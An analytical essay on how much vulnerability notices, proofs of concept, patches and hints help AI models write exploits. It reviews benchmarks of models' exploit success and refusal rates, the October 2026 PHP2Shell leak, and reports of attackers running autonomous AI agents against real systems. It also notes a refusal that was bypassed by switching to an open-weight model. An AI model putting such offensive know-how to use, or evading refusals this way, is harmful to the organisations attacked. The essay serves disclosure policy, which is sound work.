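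Both studies gave the model the program's source code. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) withheld it in tests on web applications, so the agents could only visit the site, as an outsider would. GPT-5.5 exploited 16.1% of the 110 flaws when it had only the application's address, and 33.0% when it had more concrete hints. Telling an agent which pages were faulty, without saying what was wrong with them, raised success by as much as 22 points. The agents' main weakness was exploration. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws that were two steps from the front page but only 11% of those six steps away. So naming the faulty component may help attackers more when they can't read the code. In a second set of tests, agents that had already broken into one machine tried to spread through a company-style network, and hints raised GPT-5.5's success from 31.7% to 46.3%.

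The strongest models of late 2026 still fail on hard targets when nobody tells them where to look. The testing company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra real software and hardware with no planted flaws and no set route to success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several zero-days but failed to solve most of the medium and hard challenges. The same model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, where it was given descriptions of the flaws. The targets were different, so I wouldn't attribute the whole difference in results to the descriptions, but it suggests that pointing to a flaw in a well-defended product still helps a model a great deal.

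### The effort left after a proof of concept

The most disputed thing a publisher can add to a description is a proof of concept. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on proofs of concept. It makes three tasks from each of 430 known flaws and contest challenges. In the analysis task, the model receives the code without a description and has to find and explain a flaw. In the proof-of-concept task, it also receives the description and has to show that someone can trigger the flaw. In the exploit task, it receives the same material and has to achieve something an attacker would want, such as reading private data.

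Their central idea is to score a proof of concept by how much work remains to turn it into a real attack. At level 1, it only shows that the flaw is reachable. Level 2 gives the attacker some limited effect, and level 3 gives them a general capability that they could reuse. A level 4 proof of concept is already an attack or needs only trivial changes to become one. Three security experts scored every task. Pairs of experts gave exactly the same score only about half the time, but 82% of the time they agreed on whether a task belonged in the lower two levels or the upper two. The upper two levels contained 273 of the 430 tasks. A rule that treats all proofs of concept alike is therefore crude, since some give an attacker very little and others nearly everything.

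Saebo and colleagues then tested whether the scores predict anything. Two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro, tried to write exploits for 76 flaws using the code and the description, both with and without a working proof of concept.

At level 4, the proof of concept raised DeepSeek's successes from 15 to 26 out of 27, and MiMo's from 21 to 26. At level 3, DeepSeek went from 14 to 17 out of 24, and MiMo from 11 to 18. The models also used much less computation at these levels when they had the proof of concept. Neither model exploited any of the 12 flaws at level 1, but nine of those had no known exploit and may have been impossible to exploit. The result therefore can't show that publishing a proof of concept for a level 1 flaw is safe.

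A proof of concept is already close to an exploit, so it naturally helps a model write one. I find the results without it more informative. With only the code and a description, the two models wrote working exploits for 29 and 32 of the 51 flaws at levels 3 and 4. At each level, the model that did worse without the proof of concept gained more from having it. We would expect this if extra detail mainly helps with tasks that a model can't yet do, although two models and 51 flaws are weak evidence for a general rule.

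Here are the comparisons in which researchers gave one model two amounts of information:

| Study and model | With less information | With more information |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, GPT-4 | 7% (no description) | 87% (description) |
| Wang, Shi and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 3.5% (code) | 9% (code and description) |
| Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.5, web applications | 16% (address) | 33% (concrete hints) |
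| Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.5, internal networks | 32% (entry point) | 46% (concrete hints) |
| Saebo and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, levels 3 and 4 | 57% (code and description) | 84% (proof of concept added) |
| Saebo and colleagues, MiMo V2.6 Pro, levels 3 and 4 | 63% (code and description) | 86% (proof of concept added) |

The table doesn't show a trend over time, because every study used different flaws and added a different kind of information. To find a trend, someone would have to test several generations of models on the same flaws at several levels of information. CyberGym has had these levels since 2025, when a full run cost about $3,000, but companies advertise scores for the level that includes a description.

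### Which models will do the work

An attacker who relies on a model can use a notice only if the model complies with the request. Saebo and colleagues recorded refusals as well as successes, and found that commercial and open-weight models differed sharply. In the table, "riskier tasks" means all exploit tasks plus the proofs of concept at levels 3 and 4.

| Model | Proof-of-concept tasks refused | Success on riskier tasks |
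|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | all | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% at levels 1–2, 76% at levels 3–4 | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4% at levels 1–2, 13% at levels 3–4 | 41% |
| GLM 5.3, MiMo V2.6 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | almost none | 59–64% |

The five models in the first row refused every exploit task too. They differed mostly on analysis, where GPT-6 Astra refused five of 430 requests and Opus 5.5 refused about half. Nearly all the commercial models' refusals came from filters the companies run around the model. Those filters don't apply to a model an attacker has downloaded, so the open-weight results are the better guide to what a determined attacker could do with a published notice.

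### A patch, a number or a rumour

Even without a written explanation, a patch may be more useful to a model than any advisory. In Anthropic's study *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) describe the patch as a roadmap to the bug. They gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, and it wrote eight working exploits without human help. Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours* adds that the first took less than an hour, when the Firefox release containing the fix was 18 days away.

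In a passage quoted by skybrian, Anthropic says that for some earlier exploits the model started from just a CVE number and the identifier of a code change. Though short, the identifier is enough to find the complete patch. For open-source software, shortening the advisory may therefore remove information that an attacker can get from the public code anyway.

A case from August 2026 involved even less information. Someone reported a flaw in cohttp, a library for building web services in the programming language OCaml, on 11 August, and the maintainers opened a fix for public discussion on 14 August (OSV, *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file*, 2026). Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain OCaml, wrote that his website was receiving probes for that type of flaw within about ten minutes. He concluded that automated watchers are monitoring public code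 (Willison, 2026). Madhavapeddy then searched for the flaw with his own agents, which found it "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (Schneier, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, 2026). Claude Fable refused the task, so he used the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro instead.

These are two separate observations, and neither is a measurement. The probes followed a public fix, so whoever sent them could have had the whole patch, not just a rumour. The timing may also have been a coincidence, since websites constantly receive automated probes for common types of flaw, and Willison doesn't say how many this site normally receives in a day. Even if someone was reacting to the fix, the timing alone can't show that they used a language model.

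The agents' search is better evidence about rumours, but Madhavapeddy already knew the answer when he wrote the hint and could recognise the flaw when an agent found it. An outsider might have had to sort through many false leads. We also don't know whether the agents would have found the flaw without the hint, and it would be worth running them without it to find out. Trend Micro's malware experiment lacked the same kind of control.

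People increasingly seem able to find flaws without even a rumour to guide them. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, said in a comment quoted by Willison that the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in the month before his comment. About three-quarters of them contained something worth looking at. He attributes the increase to AI. If outsiders can find flaws at this rate by themselves, a notice about any one flaw tells attackers less that they couldn't have discovered anyway. The next section describes a larger case of rediscovery from a hint, which involved PHP flaws in October.

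### Why better models make the detail matter less

If a model can usually write an exploit from the source code and two dozen words, the remaining pages of a report can't help an attacker much. This weakens the claim that detailed reports help attackers, but it equally weakens the case for redaction, because cutting the detail and keeping those two dozen words takes very little away from the attacker.

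However, this argument covers only the detail in a notice, and the notice as a whole may still help attackers more than it used to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model exploits a flaw 5% of the time with no notice, 10% with a one-line notice and 60% with a full report. A newer model manages 20%, 75% and 85%. The one-line notice used to add 5 percentage points and now adds 55, while the rest of the report used to add 50 and now adds 10. Redacting the report to one line would now do little to hinder attackers, but publishing the full report would help them slightly more than before, adding 65 points in total instead of 55.

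To remove those 55 points, a publisher would have to leave out the product's name or the nature of the flaw. But defenders need the name to know what to update, as in the imaginary ClinicDesk case, and a description of the danger may persuade a dental practice to install the update that evening. The publisher would also have to hide the patch, or at least its purpose. The realistic choice for many open-source flaws is therefore when to publish, which is why Madhavapeddy's case led Willison to question embargoes and not the wording of advisories.

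It is uncertain how closely my invented figures resemble the real ones. Researchers have measured a very large rise in what models can do with a short description, and sizeable gains from adding a proof of concept. They haven't measured a drop in how much the same detail helps from one generation of models to the next. I think a drop is likely, because some success rates are already close to 100%, but it will come at different times for different targets.

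Detail should stay useful longest to attackers who have little else to work with. When a flaw has no patch yet, a precise description may be the only guide to it. When the vendor keeps the source code private, a report that names the faulty page saves the model from the kind of exploration that GPT-5.5 did badly. Detail can also substitute for money by shortening the search. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 caused a crash in 39.7% of tasks with a $10 limit and in 66.3% with no limit, so an attacker on a small budget has more reason to want a detailed report.

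The argument also applies much better to flaws than to the rest of a threat report. A model can rediscover the flaw in ClinicDesk's calendar import by reading the program's code or testing it. But Grey Heron, the gang in the same example, also poses as a supplier and waits until the practice has closed, and a model would have to read about those tactics in a published account or think of them itself.

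## What happened when news of the PHP flaws leaked in October 2026?

In October 2026, news of two critical flaws in the programming language PHP leaked before the patches came out. PHP runs on the servers behind about 70% of websites. The flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, could let someone without a password run code on those servers. Somebody using a model needed only a rumour to find the problem, as with the cohttp library in August. But this case involved far more people, and several companies were recording what attackers did.

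### Ten weeks of silence

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one of the flaws back to 2024. A developer working for the Foundation, a non-profit that supports the language, saw the first signs of it while fixing something else. The PHP security team suspected an attacker might be able to exploit the flaw but found no way to do it. Every possible fix had drawbacks, and the team, which worked by consensus, couldn't choose one. Work stalled and restarted for months, which the Foundation calls "a structural failure".

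On 30 July 2026, the security firm Calif began auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme. On 11 August, one of its researchers reported a working attack with the same root cause as the 2024 problem. OpenAI independently reported that root cause the same day. The security company Wiz sent more ways to exploit it on 24 August, and OpenAI sent others on 18 September. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) partly credits AI for Calif's working exploits.

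Several teams found the danger in PHP before anything leaked, so a capable attacker could presumably have found it too. The teams may not have been entirely separate, though, since Calif was working under OpenAI's programme. The 2024 episode also shows that knowing where a fault lies may not be enough to exploit it, because PHP's own developers had known about that one for two years without seeing how.

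The Foundation and its partners planned to publish on 22 October, 72 days after the first report and within the 90 days that many researchers allow. Nils Adermann, a Foundation board member, says that close to 100 vendors were working under the embargo. An embargo with that many participants is easily broken. If each of 100 organisations independently had a 1% chance of leaking (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be 63%.

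### The leak and the early release

At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online. Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026) traces the news to a post on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The post cited a "reliable source" for a coming announcement of two PHP flaws with the maximum severity score. Someone on X added the catalogue numbers and said every version since PHP 5 was vulnerable. Later that day, the security company watchTowr confirmed the flaws were real. The person behind the leak didn't know of any restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

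These posts identified the product, the type of flaw and its severity, but not which part of PHP was faulty. The catalogue numbers had only been reserved, so they didn't lead to a patch either.

The PHP project responded by announcing the release publicly and bringing it forward a day, to 21 October, while distributors were still preparing their packages. About half an hour later, Calif mistakenly posted a video of its proof of concept (Katie Moussouris, *PHP2Shell*, 2026). At 07:41 UTC on 21 October, Chainguard, which distributes ready-built copies of open-source software, published versions containing the fix. It had received the patch under the embargo, and the agreed release time was 14:00.

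### Was Chainguard right to go early?

The Foundation accused Chainguard of disregarding weeks of work by many parties (Barnes, 2026, *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*). Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, gave three reasons for the decision to release early: his team had needed very little effort to find the flaw and build an exploit, much about the coming fixes was already public, and attackers were using exploits. He said that several vendors in the disclosure group had confirmed the attacks by the night of 20 October, and that disclosure guidelines allow an early release in that situation. He apologised for the added stress on PHP's maintainers but stood by his decision.

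Adermann, who wrote the Foundation's statement, called the claim about exploits false. He said the vendors had reported only that people were probing the flaws and trying to exploit them. The Foundation also says its security team had found no working exploit by the time of the release.

The two men partly disagree about what counts as an exploit in use. Several other companies recorded attempts before the patches came out, so Lorenc was right that people were trying to exploit the flaws. Observers later reported that some attempts had succeeded, but their reports don't show that any had by that night. Barnes sides with the Foundation and argues that embargoes couldn't exist if probing were enough to end them, because someone is always probing. That seems a good answer to Lorenc's third reason.

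His first reason is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone having seen an attack. If Chainguard could find the flaw in a night, attackers might too, so every hour of waiting carried some risk. But that is a reason for everyone to release the fix earlier. When one distributor went first, its users got the fix about six hours early, but anyone could compare the fixed version with the old one to look for the flaw while most PHP users still had nothing to install. It isn't clear whether any attacker did so.

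Lorenc and Adermann also disagree about whether Chainguard warned anyone. Lorenc says he immediately notified "the group", and Adermann says there was no communication with the PHP team. Both accounts could be true if Lorenc notified only other vendors.

### One night with a frontier model

Lorenc's account of how his team found the flaw is also the case's main evidence of how little a notice needs to reveal. He says one of the original researchers told Chainguard on Friday 16 October that something was coming in PHP. That night, the team used its own tools and a frontier AI model, with a basic prompt to look for serious flaws in PHP, and found the same issue. Chainguard received the full details on Saturday and confirmed that some of its findings matched the original report. Moussouris concludes that giving skilled people a hint amounts to disclosing the flaw.

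Chainguard's search is better evidence than the cohttp search because its team searched first and compared its findings with the report afterwards. In the cohttp search, the person writing the hint already knew the answer. But this is still one company's account of one success, and Lorenc cited the ease of the search when defending the early release. He says only that "some" findings matched, and an attacker without the original report would have had to work out which ones were real.

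The hint also seems to have helped the people more than the model. As Lorenc describes it, the prompt contained little more than the name of a very famous program, which anyone could have supplied without the hint. The hint gave the team a reason to search PHP that evening and confidence that there was something to find.

That can save a lot of time. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a team has 200 programs it might search, each takes one night, and only one contains a flaw this serious. Searching in random order, the team would need about 100 nights on average to find it. A hint that names the program would reduce this to one night. For PHP the saving is probably much smaller, because any team would put a program used by most of the web near the top of its list.

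Nobody has reported running the same search without the hint. The closest comparison is a scan of PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the PHP Foundation arranged earlier in 2026. The Foundation credits the later reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz, not this scan, with making the full danger clear. A general scan might be less effective than a search by people who know there is something to find, but the difference could equally come from the tools, the effort or the way people checked the results. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz found the problem without the hint, so Chainguard might have too.

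### Attempts, failures and a few successes

On 22 October, Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attempted attacks came on 17 October. The same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had seen no attack succeed. Both reports could be right, because a server can record an attempted attack that has no chance of working.

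The date of 17 October comes from Amazon and is one day after Chainguard heard the hint and three days before the public leak. If these were real attacks, whoever sent them had either found the flaws or heard about them privately, so the sender did not need the public leak. These might instead have come from one of the many people then testing the fixes.

OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes attempts to exploit the flaws on the company's decoy servers, which record attacks. The first came at 21:57 UTC on 20 October, about seven hours after the catalogue numbers began to circulate and 16 hours before the patch. The decoys can't be broken into through these flaws, so they would have recorded only attempts even if the attackers had a working exploit.

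Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw much more. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, reported thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes and millions by the following day. Even if there were nearly 10,000 attempts before the announcement and only 10,000 in the 45 minutes after it, the hourly rate rose about thirteenfold. But the announcement brought the patch, technical details and worldwide publicity all at once, so the rise can't show which of them the attackers were responding to.

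The number of attempts is also a poor guide to the number of attackers. Security firms linked some of the traffic to botnets, networks of hijacked machines that can repeat an attack automatically (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*).

Most of the exploit code in circulation was bad. Dozens of experts told Greig that no attempt had succeeded by 23 October, and argued that most of the available proofs of concept worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. The security company Sophos reported a success, then retracted the claim. Adrian Sanabria, who was following the reports, wrote in the second week that none of the public exploits appeared to work. He added that Calif and another security firm, Trail of Bits, apparently had working ones but hadn't released them.

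Language models probably wrote some of the broken code, since they make it easy to produce something that looks like an exploit. But people also write exploits that don't work, so failure alone doesn't show who wrote the code. The PHP security team has a similar problem with reports from people trying to help. Since 1 July it has published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The Foundation attributes the growth in reports to AI-assisted research.

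Skilled people did better. Matt Suiche, a researcher at the startup Tolmo, said his team had built a working exploit in less than a day. But Thomas Caspers, vice-president of Germany's cyber agency, said the flaws seemed "a little bit more complicated than expected to exploit", and that his agency had expected attackers to move much faster. These statements could both be true if Suiche's team was attacking a machine it had set up itself, because an exploit that works there may fail on a stranger's server with different software and settings.

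The first attacks confirmed to have succeeded were on decoys that were deliberately vulnerable, unlike OffSeq's. Sanabria credits the finding to a researcher at the AI company Perplexity and says he had not yet seen evidence of any real breach. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes the same stage.

On 28 October, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attacks on targets in four countries had compromised 24 firewalls and led to a breach of a network linked to the US government. The article attributes the breach to hackers linked to China. The earlier statements from officials may still have been accurate, since they described only what those agencies had seen by 22 October. Research cited by Sanabria also suggests that public code is a weak guide to what a well-resourced group has in private.

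Firewalls are also a plausible place for the first real breaches. PHP runs inside many routers, storage devices and other appliances, and an owner who updates a website may not think of them. Sanabria advised people to patch public websites first and treated appliances as low risk only if untrusted networks couldn't reach them, but firewalls are often exposed to such networks.

### Was the alarm proportionate?

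Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution on 21 October, according to Greig (2026) in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. Banks and airlines in Japan suspended services. In December, Irei (2026) recalled in *PHP2Shell postmortem* that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that had temporarily limited access to their sites, and asked whether the industry had faced a real emergency or overreacted.

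The precautions probably helped keep the number of known breaches small, so the low number doesn't settle the question. Whittaker concluded at the end of October that a wave of mass hacks had largely been averted, but nobody can observe how many hacks there would otherwise have been. Some of this may have been luck, since the flaws proved harder to exploit than expected.

By 21 October, Calif had shown that the attack worked against default settings, and Chainguard had said it found the flaw in a night. That evidence clearly justified urgent patching. Taking a service offline is harder to defend, and made most sense for organisations that couldn't patch within hours, of which there were probably many. Operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the new package and how to tell whether it had arrived, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws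 That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

### What attackers had at each stage

Different people had different amounts of information as the case unfolded, which makes it look a little like the experiments in the previous section:

| Stage | Information available | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| Private hint, 16 October | Something is coming in PHP | Chainguard finds the issue that night |
| Public leak, 20 October | Product, severity, type of flaw and affected versions, then a video | Attempts, but no confirmed success |
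| Early builds, 21 October, 07:41 UTC | A ready-built copy of the fix | More attempts, but no confirmed success |
| Full release, 21 October, 14:00 UTC | Patch and technical details, but no working exploit from Calif | Millions of attempts, successes on decoys, then a report of 24 compromised firewalls |

This comparison can't isolate the effect of the information, because the people who had it also differed. The quickest known success came from the least information because a professional team with a frontier model and good tools received it. The general public got far more information and mostly produced code that didn't work. The case supports the idea that a hint can be enough for skilled people, and suggests that a full notice and access to a model don't make other people skilled. However, these flaws may be unusually hard to exploit, and the same members of the public might have managed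 to exploit an easier one.

We can't determine from this case what a more or less detailed notice would have done, because everyone received the same one. If Calif had published its working exploit, the botnets would probably have had something much better to repeat. That is a good reason to think withholding it helped, but there is no comparison case in which the exploit was released. A less detailed notice might have delayed some attackers by a few hours, but they would still have had the patch.

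### The comparison with 2008

Moussouris compares PHP2Shell with the flaw that Dan Kaminsky found in DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. In 2008, she helped him gather the companies that had to fix the flaw, an effort she describes as the first attempt at multiparty disclosure on that scale. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public until people had time to patch. The patches also fixed the flaw in a way that made it hard to identify. Thirteen days after the patches came out, the security company Matasano accidentally published a blog post that broke the embargo.

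Moussouris sees the same conditions in 2026, with AI added. She argues that each new finder adds another party to an embargo that can't include everyone, which makes a leak more likely. The research community has also grown too large for one person to keep it quiet by asking politely.

The thirteen days and Chainguard's one night measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show that the process has sped up. The thirteen days ended when a company published by accident, so they are weak evidence of how quickly a determined team could have worked out the flaw. Chainguard's figure is the time one team took to rediscover a flaw, and its findings didn't become public then.

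The order of events is a better comparison. In 2008, users had almost two weeks to install the patches before the details came out. In 2026, news of the flaws leaked about 23 hours before the official patches, though without the technical details. Kaminsky's second precaution is probably less effective now too, since Anthropic's tests on Firefox showed that models can turn some patches into exploits. PHP users still had several days before anyone reported a real breach, largely because the flaws were difficult to exploit, which the people coordinating the next disclosure can't control.

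## Are real attackers feeding public security material to models?

The chats of the ransomware gang Conti, leaked in early 2022, show that attackers were reading defenders' threat reports before language models could do much with them. The chats are weak evidence that the reports make attacks easier, because a gang can have good reasons to read about itself and its rivals without wanting to build anything.

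Few people doubt that attackers use models too. Cybersecurity Dive quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, as saying "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". But that could include uses as minor as translating an email. For publishers, it matters more whether attackers give their models public notices, patches and reports, and whether successful attacks follow.

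### Published flaws in bulk

Some of the most direct evidence comes from companies that run models, because they can see what suspicious accounts ask for. Google Threat Intelligence Group publishes a quarterly report on attackers' use of AI, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. The February 2026 edition reports that government-backed groups regularly use Google's model Gemini to research publicly known flaws.

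The May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse one CVE after another and check proofs of concept. Google judges that this gave the group a larger stock of exploits than it could practically have managed without AI.

This is close to what publishers fear, since CVE entries are public notices. But Google counted prompts, not successful exploits or victims. A state group also has specialists who could exploit many of these flaws by hand. The benefit Google describes is mainly in volume, so it is little evidence of whether models enable people to carry out attacks they couldn't before.

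Google also saw attackers experimenting with a public collection of more than 85,000 flaws reported to the Chinese platform WooYun between 2010 and 2016. The attackers gave this material to a model as examples to help it notice similar mistakes in other programs. Google explains why this might work but doesn't report a comparison of the same model with and without the collection.

In coordinated disclosure, publishers usually assume that the details of a flaw become less dangerous as people install the patch. That is true of attacks on the same flaw, but if models can use old reports to find new flaws, the details of a ten-year-old flaw may still help attackers.

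### One operator's exposed files

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found direct evidence of an attacker feeding advisories to a model. It got an unusually full view of this attacker, a Chinese-speaking operator, because the operator's own AI agent accidentally exposed working files on the open internet. The operator had built an automated feed of newly disclosed flaws. It collected notices from 17 sources, mainly makers of network equipment, used the Chinese model DeepSeek to pick out the exploitable flaws, and sent alerts. A defender could use almost the same system to decide what to patch first.

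The operator also used an agent running on DeepSeek to attack real systems. For one session in May 2026, Unit 42 recovered no human instructions after the initial task. The agent looked for known flaws with public exploit code and then for systems that had those flaws. It found 84 installations of one product but only one vulnerable target. For another product, it sampled about 100 of 25,209 exposed systems in China and found three vulnerable versions. Every attempt failed because the targets weren't configured in the way the exploits required.

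The operator did better with manual attacks that used other flaws with CVE numbers, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 systems. Public information about flaws seems to have helped this attacker more through manual work than through the autonomous agent, though the flaws and targets differed, so the comparison isn't clean. The manual work may also have involved a model. Unit 42 found signs that the operator had used OpenAI's coding tool Codex in the folders for developing exploits, but no chat logs survived. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its policies, and that it had disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign.

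Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* quotes a Unit 42 director who said AI had dramatically increased the speed and scale of the operator's campaigns. That is plausible for choosing targets, but Unit 42's estimate that the agent did hundreds of hours of analysis in minutes seems generous, since the agent probed only about 40 addresses for the second product. Unit 42 also calls the margin of failure narrow, because targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. To judge this, we would need to know how many of the thousands of systems the agent never checked had such settings.

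### An attack system that works from patches

In November 2026, Google described a system that worked from vendors' patches and attacked websites without human direction. According to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), Google's analysts believe it carried out the first cyberattack run by AI from start to finish. They found the system on an exposed staging server, where attackers prepare their work and store stolen data. The victims' data on the server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Comments in the code were in Russian, but Google didn't name a group or a state.

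*Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) notes that two months earlier, Google had said it had not observed fully autonomous attack systems in use against real targets. Attackers may have built such a system before Google found one. Unit 42 had already reported in July that an agent was attacking real systems without further instructions, although it never broke into any of them.

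The stolen data makes this stronger evidence than a log of prompts, because somebody had evidently broken in somewhere. It is still unclear how much of the success came from patches, because the same server held scripts for guessing passwords, which don't depend on any published flaw. A count of victims alone wouldn't show how many patches the system had turned into working exploits.

The case also gives publishers little reason to shorten their advisories, since the system worked from the patches themselves.

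### Attacks within days of a notice

In February 2026, attackers exploited a flaw in software from BeyondTrust, which sells remote-access tools. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google saw one group using the flaw within four days of its disclosure and five more within seven days. An autonomous research agent from the company Hacktron AI had found the flaw.

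Six groups are unlikely to have found the same flaw independently in the same week, so the notice, or material based on it, probably helped most of them. But the timing doesn't show that any of them used a model, because an experienced exploit writer can write an exploit from a notice within a few days without one, and one group can pass its exploit to others. The known use of AI in this case was by the people who found and reported the flaw.

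The PaperCut case has better evidence of model use. In late August, attackers combined two flaws in PaperCut's print-management servers and exploited them as zero-days. Riley reports that security researchers, including those at the company Huntress, used language models to write working exploits within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, the monitoring company GreyNoise tracked a separate campaign that hit hundreds of organisations. Investigators believe the campaign's operators used models to build their exploits.

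The researchers' result shows that attackers with a similar model and similar skill had time to do the same before the campaign began, but not that they did. Somebody had a working exploit before the notice came out, so the later attackers might have obtained a copy or learned from the earlier attacks. Even if investigators are right that the attackers used models, the campaign doesn't show how much the models helped, because a skilled team might have done the same work in four days without them.

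### Why the average is below zero

Security companies often summarise such cases with time-to-exploit, the time from a flaw's disclosure or patch to its first known exploitation. Google's mean of minus seven days, mentioned earlier, is negative because it includes zero-days, some of which attackers exploit long before any notice exists. It therefore doesn't show that attackers have become very quick at using notices.

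Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws in a year, three of them 60 days before the patch and the rest 10 days after it. These figures and the two changes in the table are invented.

| | Mean time-to-exploit | Median time-to-exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Three zero-days and seven n-days | −11 days | 10 days |
| Attackers exploit the n-days in 5 days instead of 10 | −14.5 days | 5 days |
| One of the n-days becomes a zero-day | −18 days | 10 days |

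The mean is negative in the first row even though attackers exploited most of the flaws after the patch. If attackers use public information twice as fast, the mean falls by 3.5 days, but if one n-day is replaced with a zero-day, it falls by 7 days. A publisher therefore can't tell from a falling mean whether notices have become more useful to attackers.

The median is better for this purpose because a few very early attacks have little effect on it. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* reports figures from the security company Rapid7 for the time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. In 2025, the median fell from 8.5 days to five and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. Compared with that median, the four days in the BeyondTrust case were not unusual.

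The median may have fallen because attackers are using notices faster, because CISA became quicker at listing flaws, or because more of the listed flaws were zero-days. Data from VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, supports the zero-day explanation. Of 884 flaws known to have been exploited in 2025, attackers exploited nearly a third on or before the day of disclosure, up from about a quarter in 2024.

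As far as VulnCheck could tell, attackers exploited the other two-thirds, roughly 600 flaws, only after disclosure, so public material could still have helped in those cases. Rapid7 itself attributes the change to attackers using existing methods faster, not to their becoming much more sophisticated. Its figures predate most of the 2026 models, so they may understate how fast attackers work now.

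### More published flaws, and more exploited ones

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded from the totals for January to August that AI is measurably changing how quickly vulnerabilities are discovered and exploited. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Greig. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

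That is an increase of two-thirds, from about 10.6 exploited flaws a month to 17.6. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports growth in exploitation of almost 100%, which may be a comparison with the same months of 2025.

Exploited flaws are still a tiny share of the total. CISA counted more than 67,000 new CVEs in 2026 by late September, so the 141 exploited flaws Google counted are about 0.2% of them. The periods don't match exactly, and attackers will presumably exploit some of the recent flaws later. Google also counts far fewer exploited flaws than VulnCheck does, perhaps partly because Google includes only those disclosed in the same period. But even VulnCheck's chief technology officer, Jacob Baines, says that barely 1% of the flaws disclosed in 2025 were exploited.

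The share of published flaws that are exploited doesn't seem to have risen much either. If every month of 2025 had as many disclosures as January 2026, 127 exploited flaws were also about 0.2% of that year's total. Given the upward trend, 2025 likely had fewer disclosures, which would make its share higher. So attackers are exploiting more flaws, but a typical published flaw is not obviously more likely to be exploited than before.

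This doesn't show that models have made no difference to attackers. AI tools are also helping defenders find and report many more flaws, and attackers may have no interest in most of them. These extra reports would lower the share of flaws that are exploited and could hide a real rise in attacks on the flaws that attackers want. A better test would compare flaws of the same type and severity, in equally common products, from before and after capable models became available.

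For a publisher, the small share mainly means that the risk depends on which flaw is being published. A vendor whose product sits at the edge of thousands of company networks should expect attackers to read its advisory. Google found that 14% of the exploited flaws were in edge and security appliances. The maker of an obscure program probably has less reason to worry, although that could change if models make it easy enough to attack programs that were once too rare to be worth the effort.

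### Are attackers moving to n-days?

Google's September study attributes the rise in exploitation to fast, targeted use of high-risk exploits rather than to a large increase in new zero-days. The researchers say only that it "is possible" that attackers are shifting towards having models analyse patches, advisories and proofs of concept, which may be easier or more efficient than searching for unknown flaws. This reasoning is sensible because a patch gives a model a limited amount of material to examine and guarantees that there is a flaw to find.

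Google's own zero-day counts make the shift look less certain. According to Otto, Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. If "earlier in the year" covers January to July, 2026 had 99 zero-days by the end of August. That is more than in any full year from 2021 to 2025, for which SafeBreach's *AI & The Vulnerability Lifecycle* (2026) gives totals of between 76 and 98.

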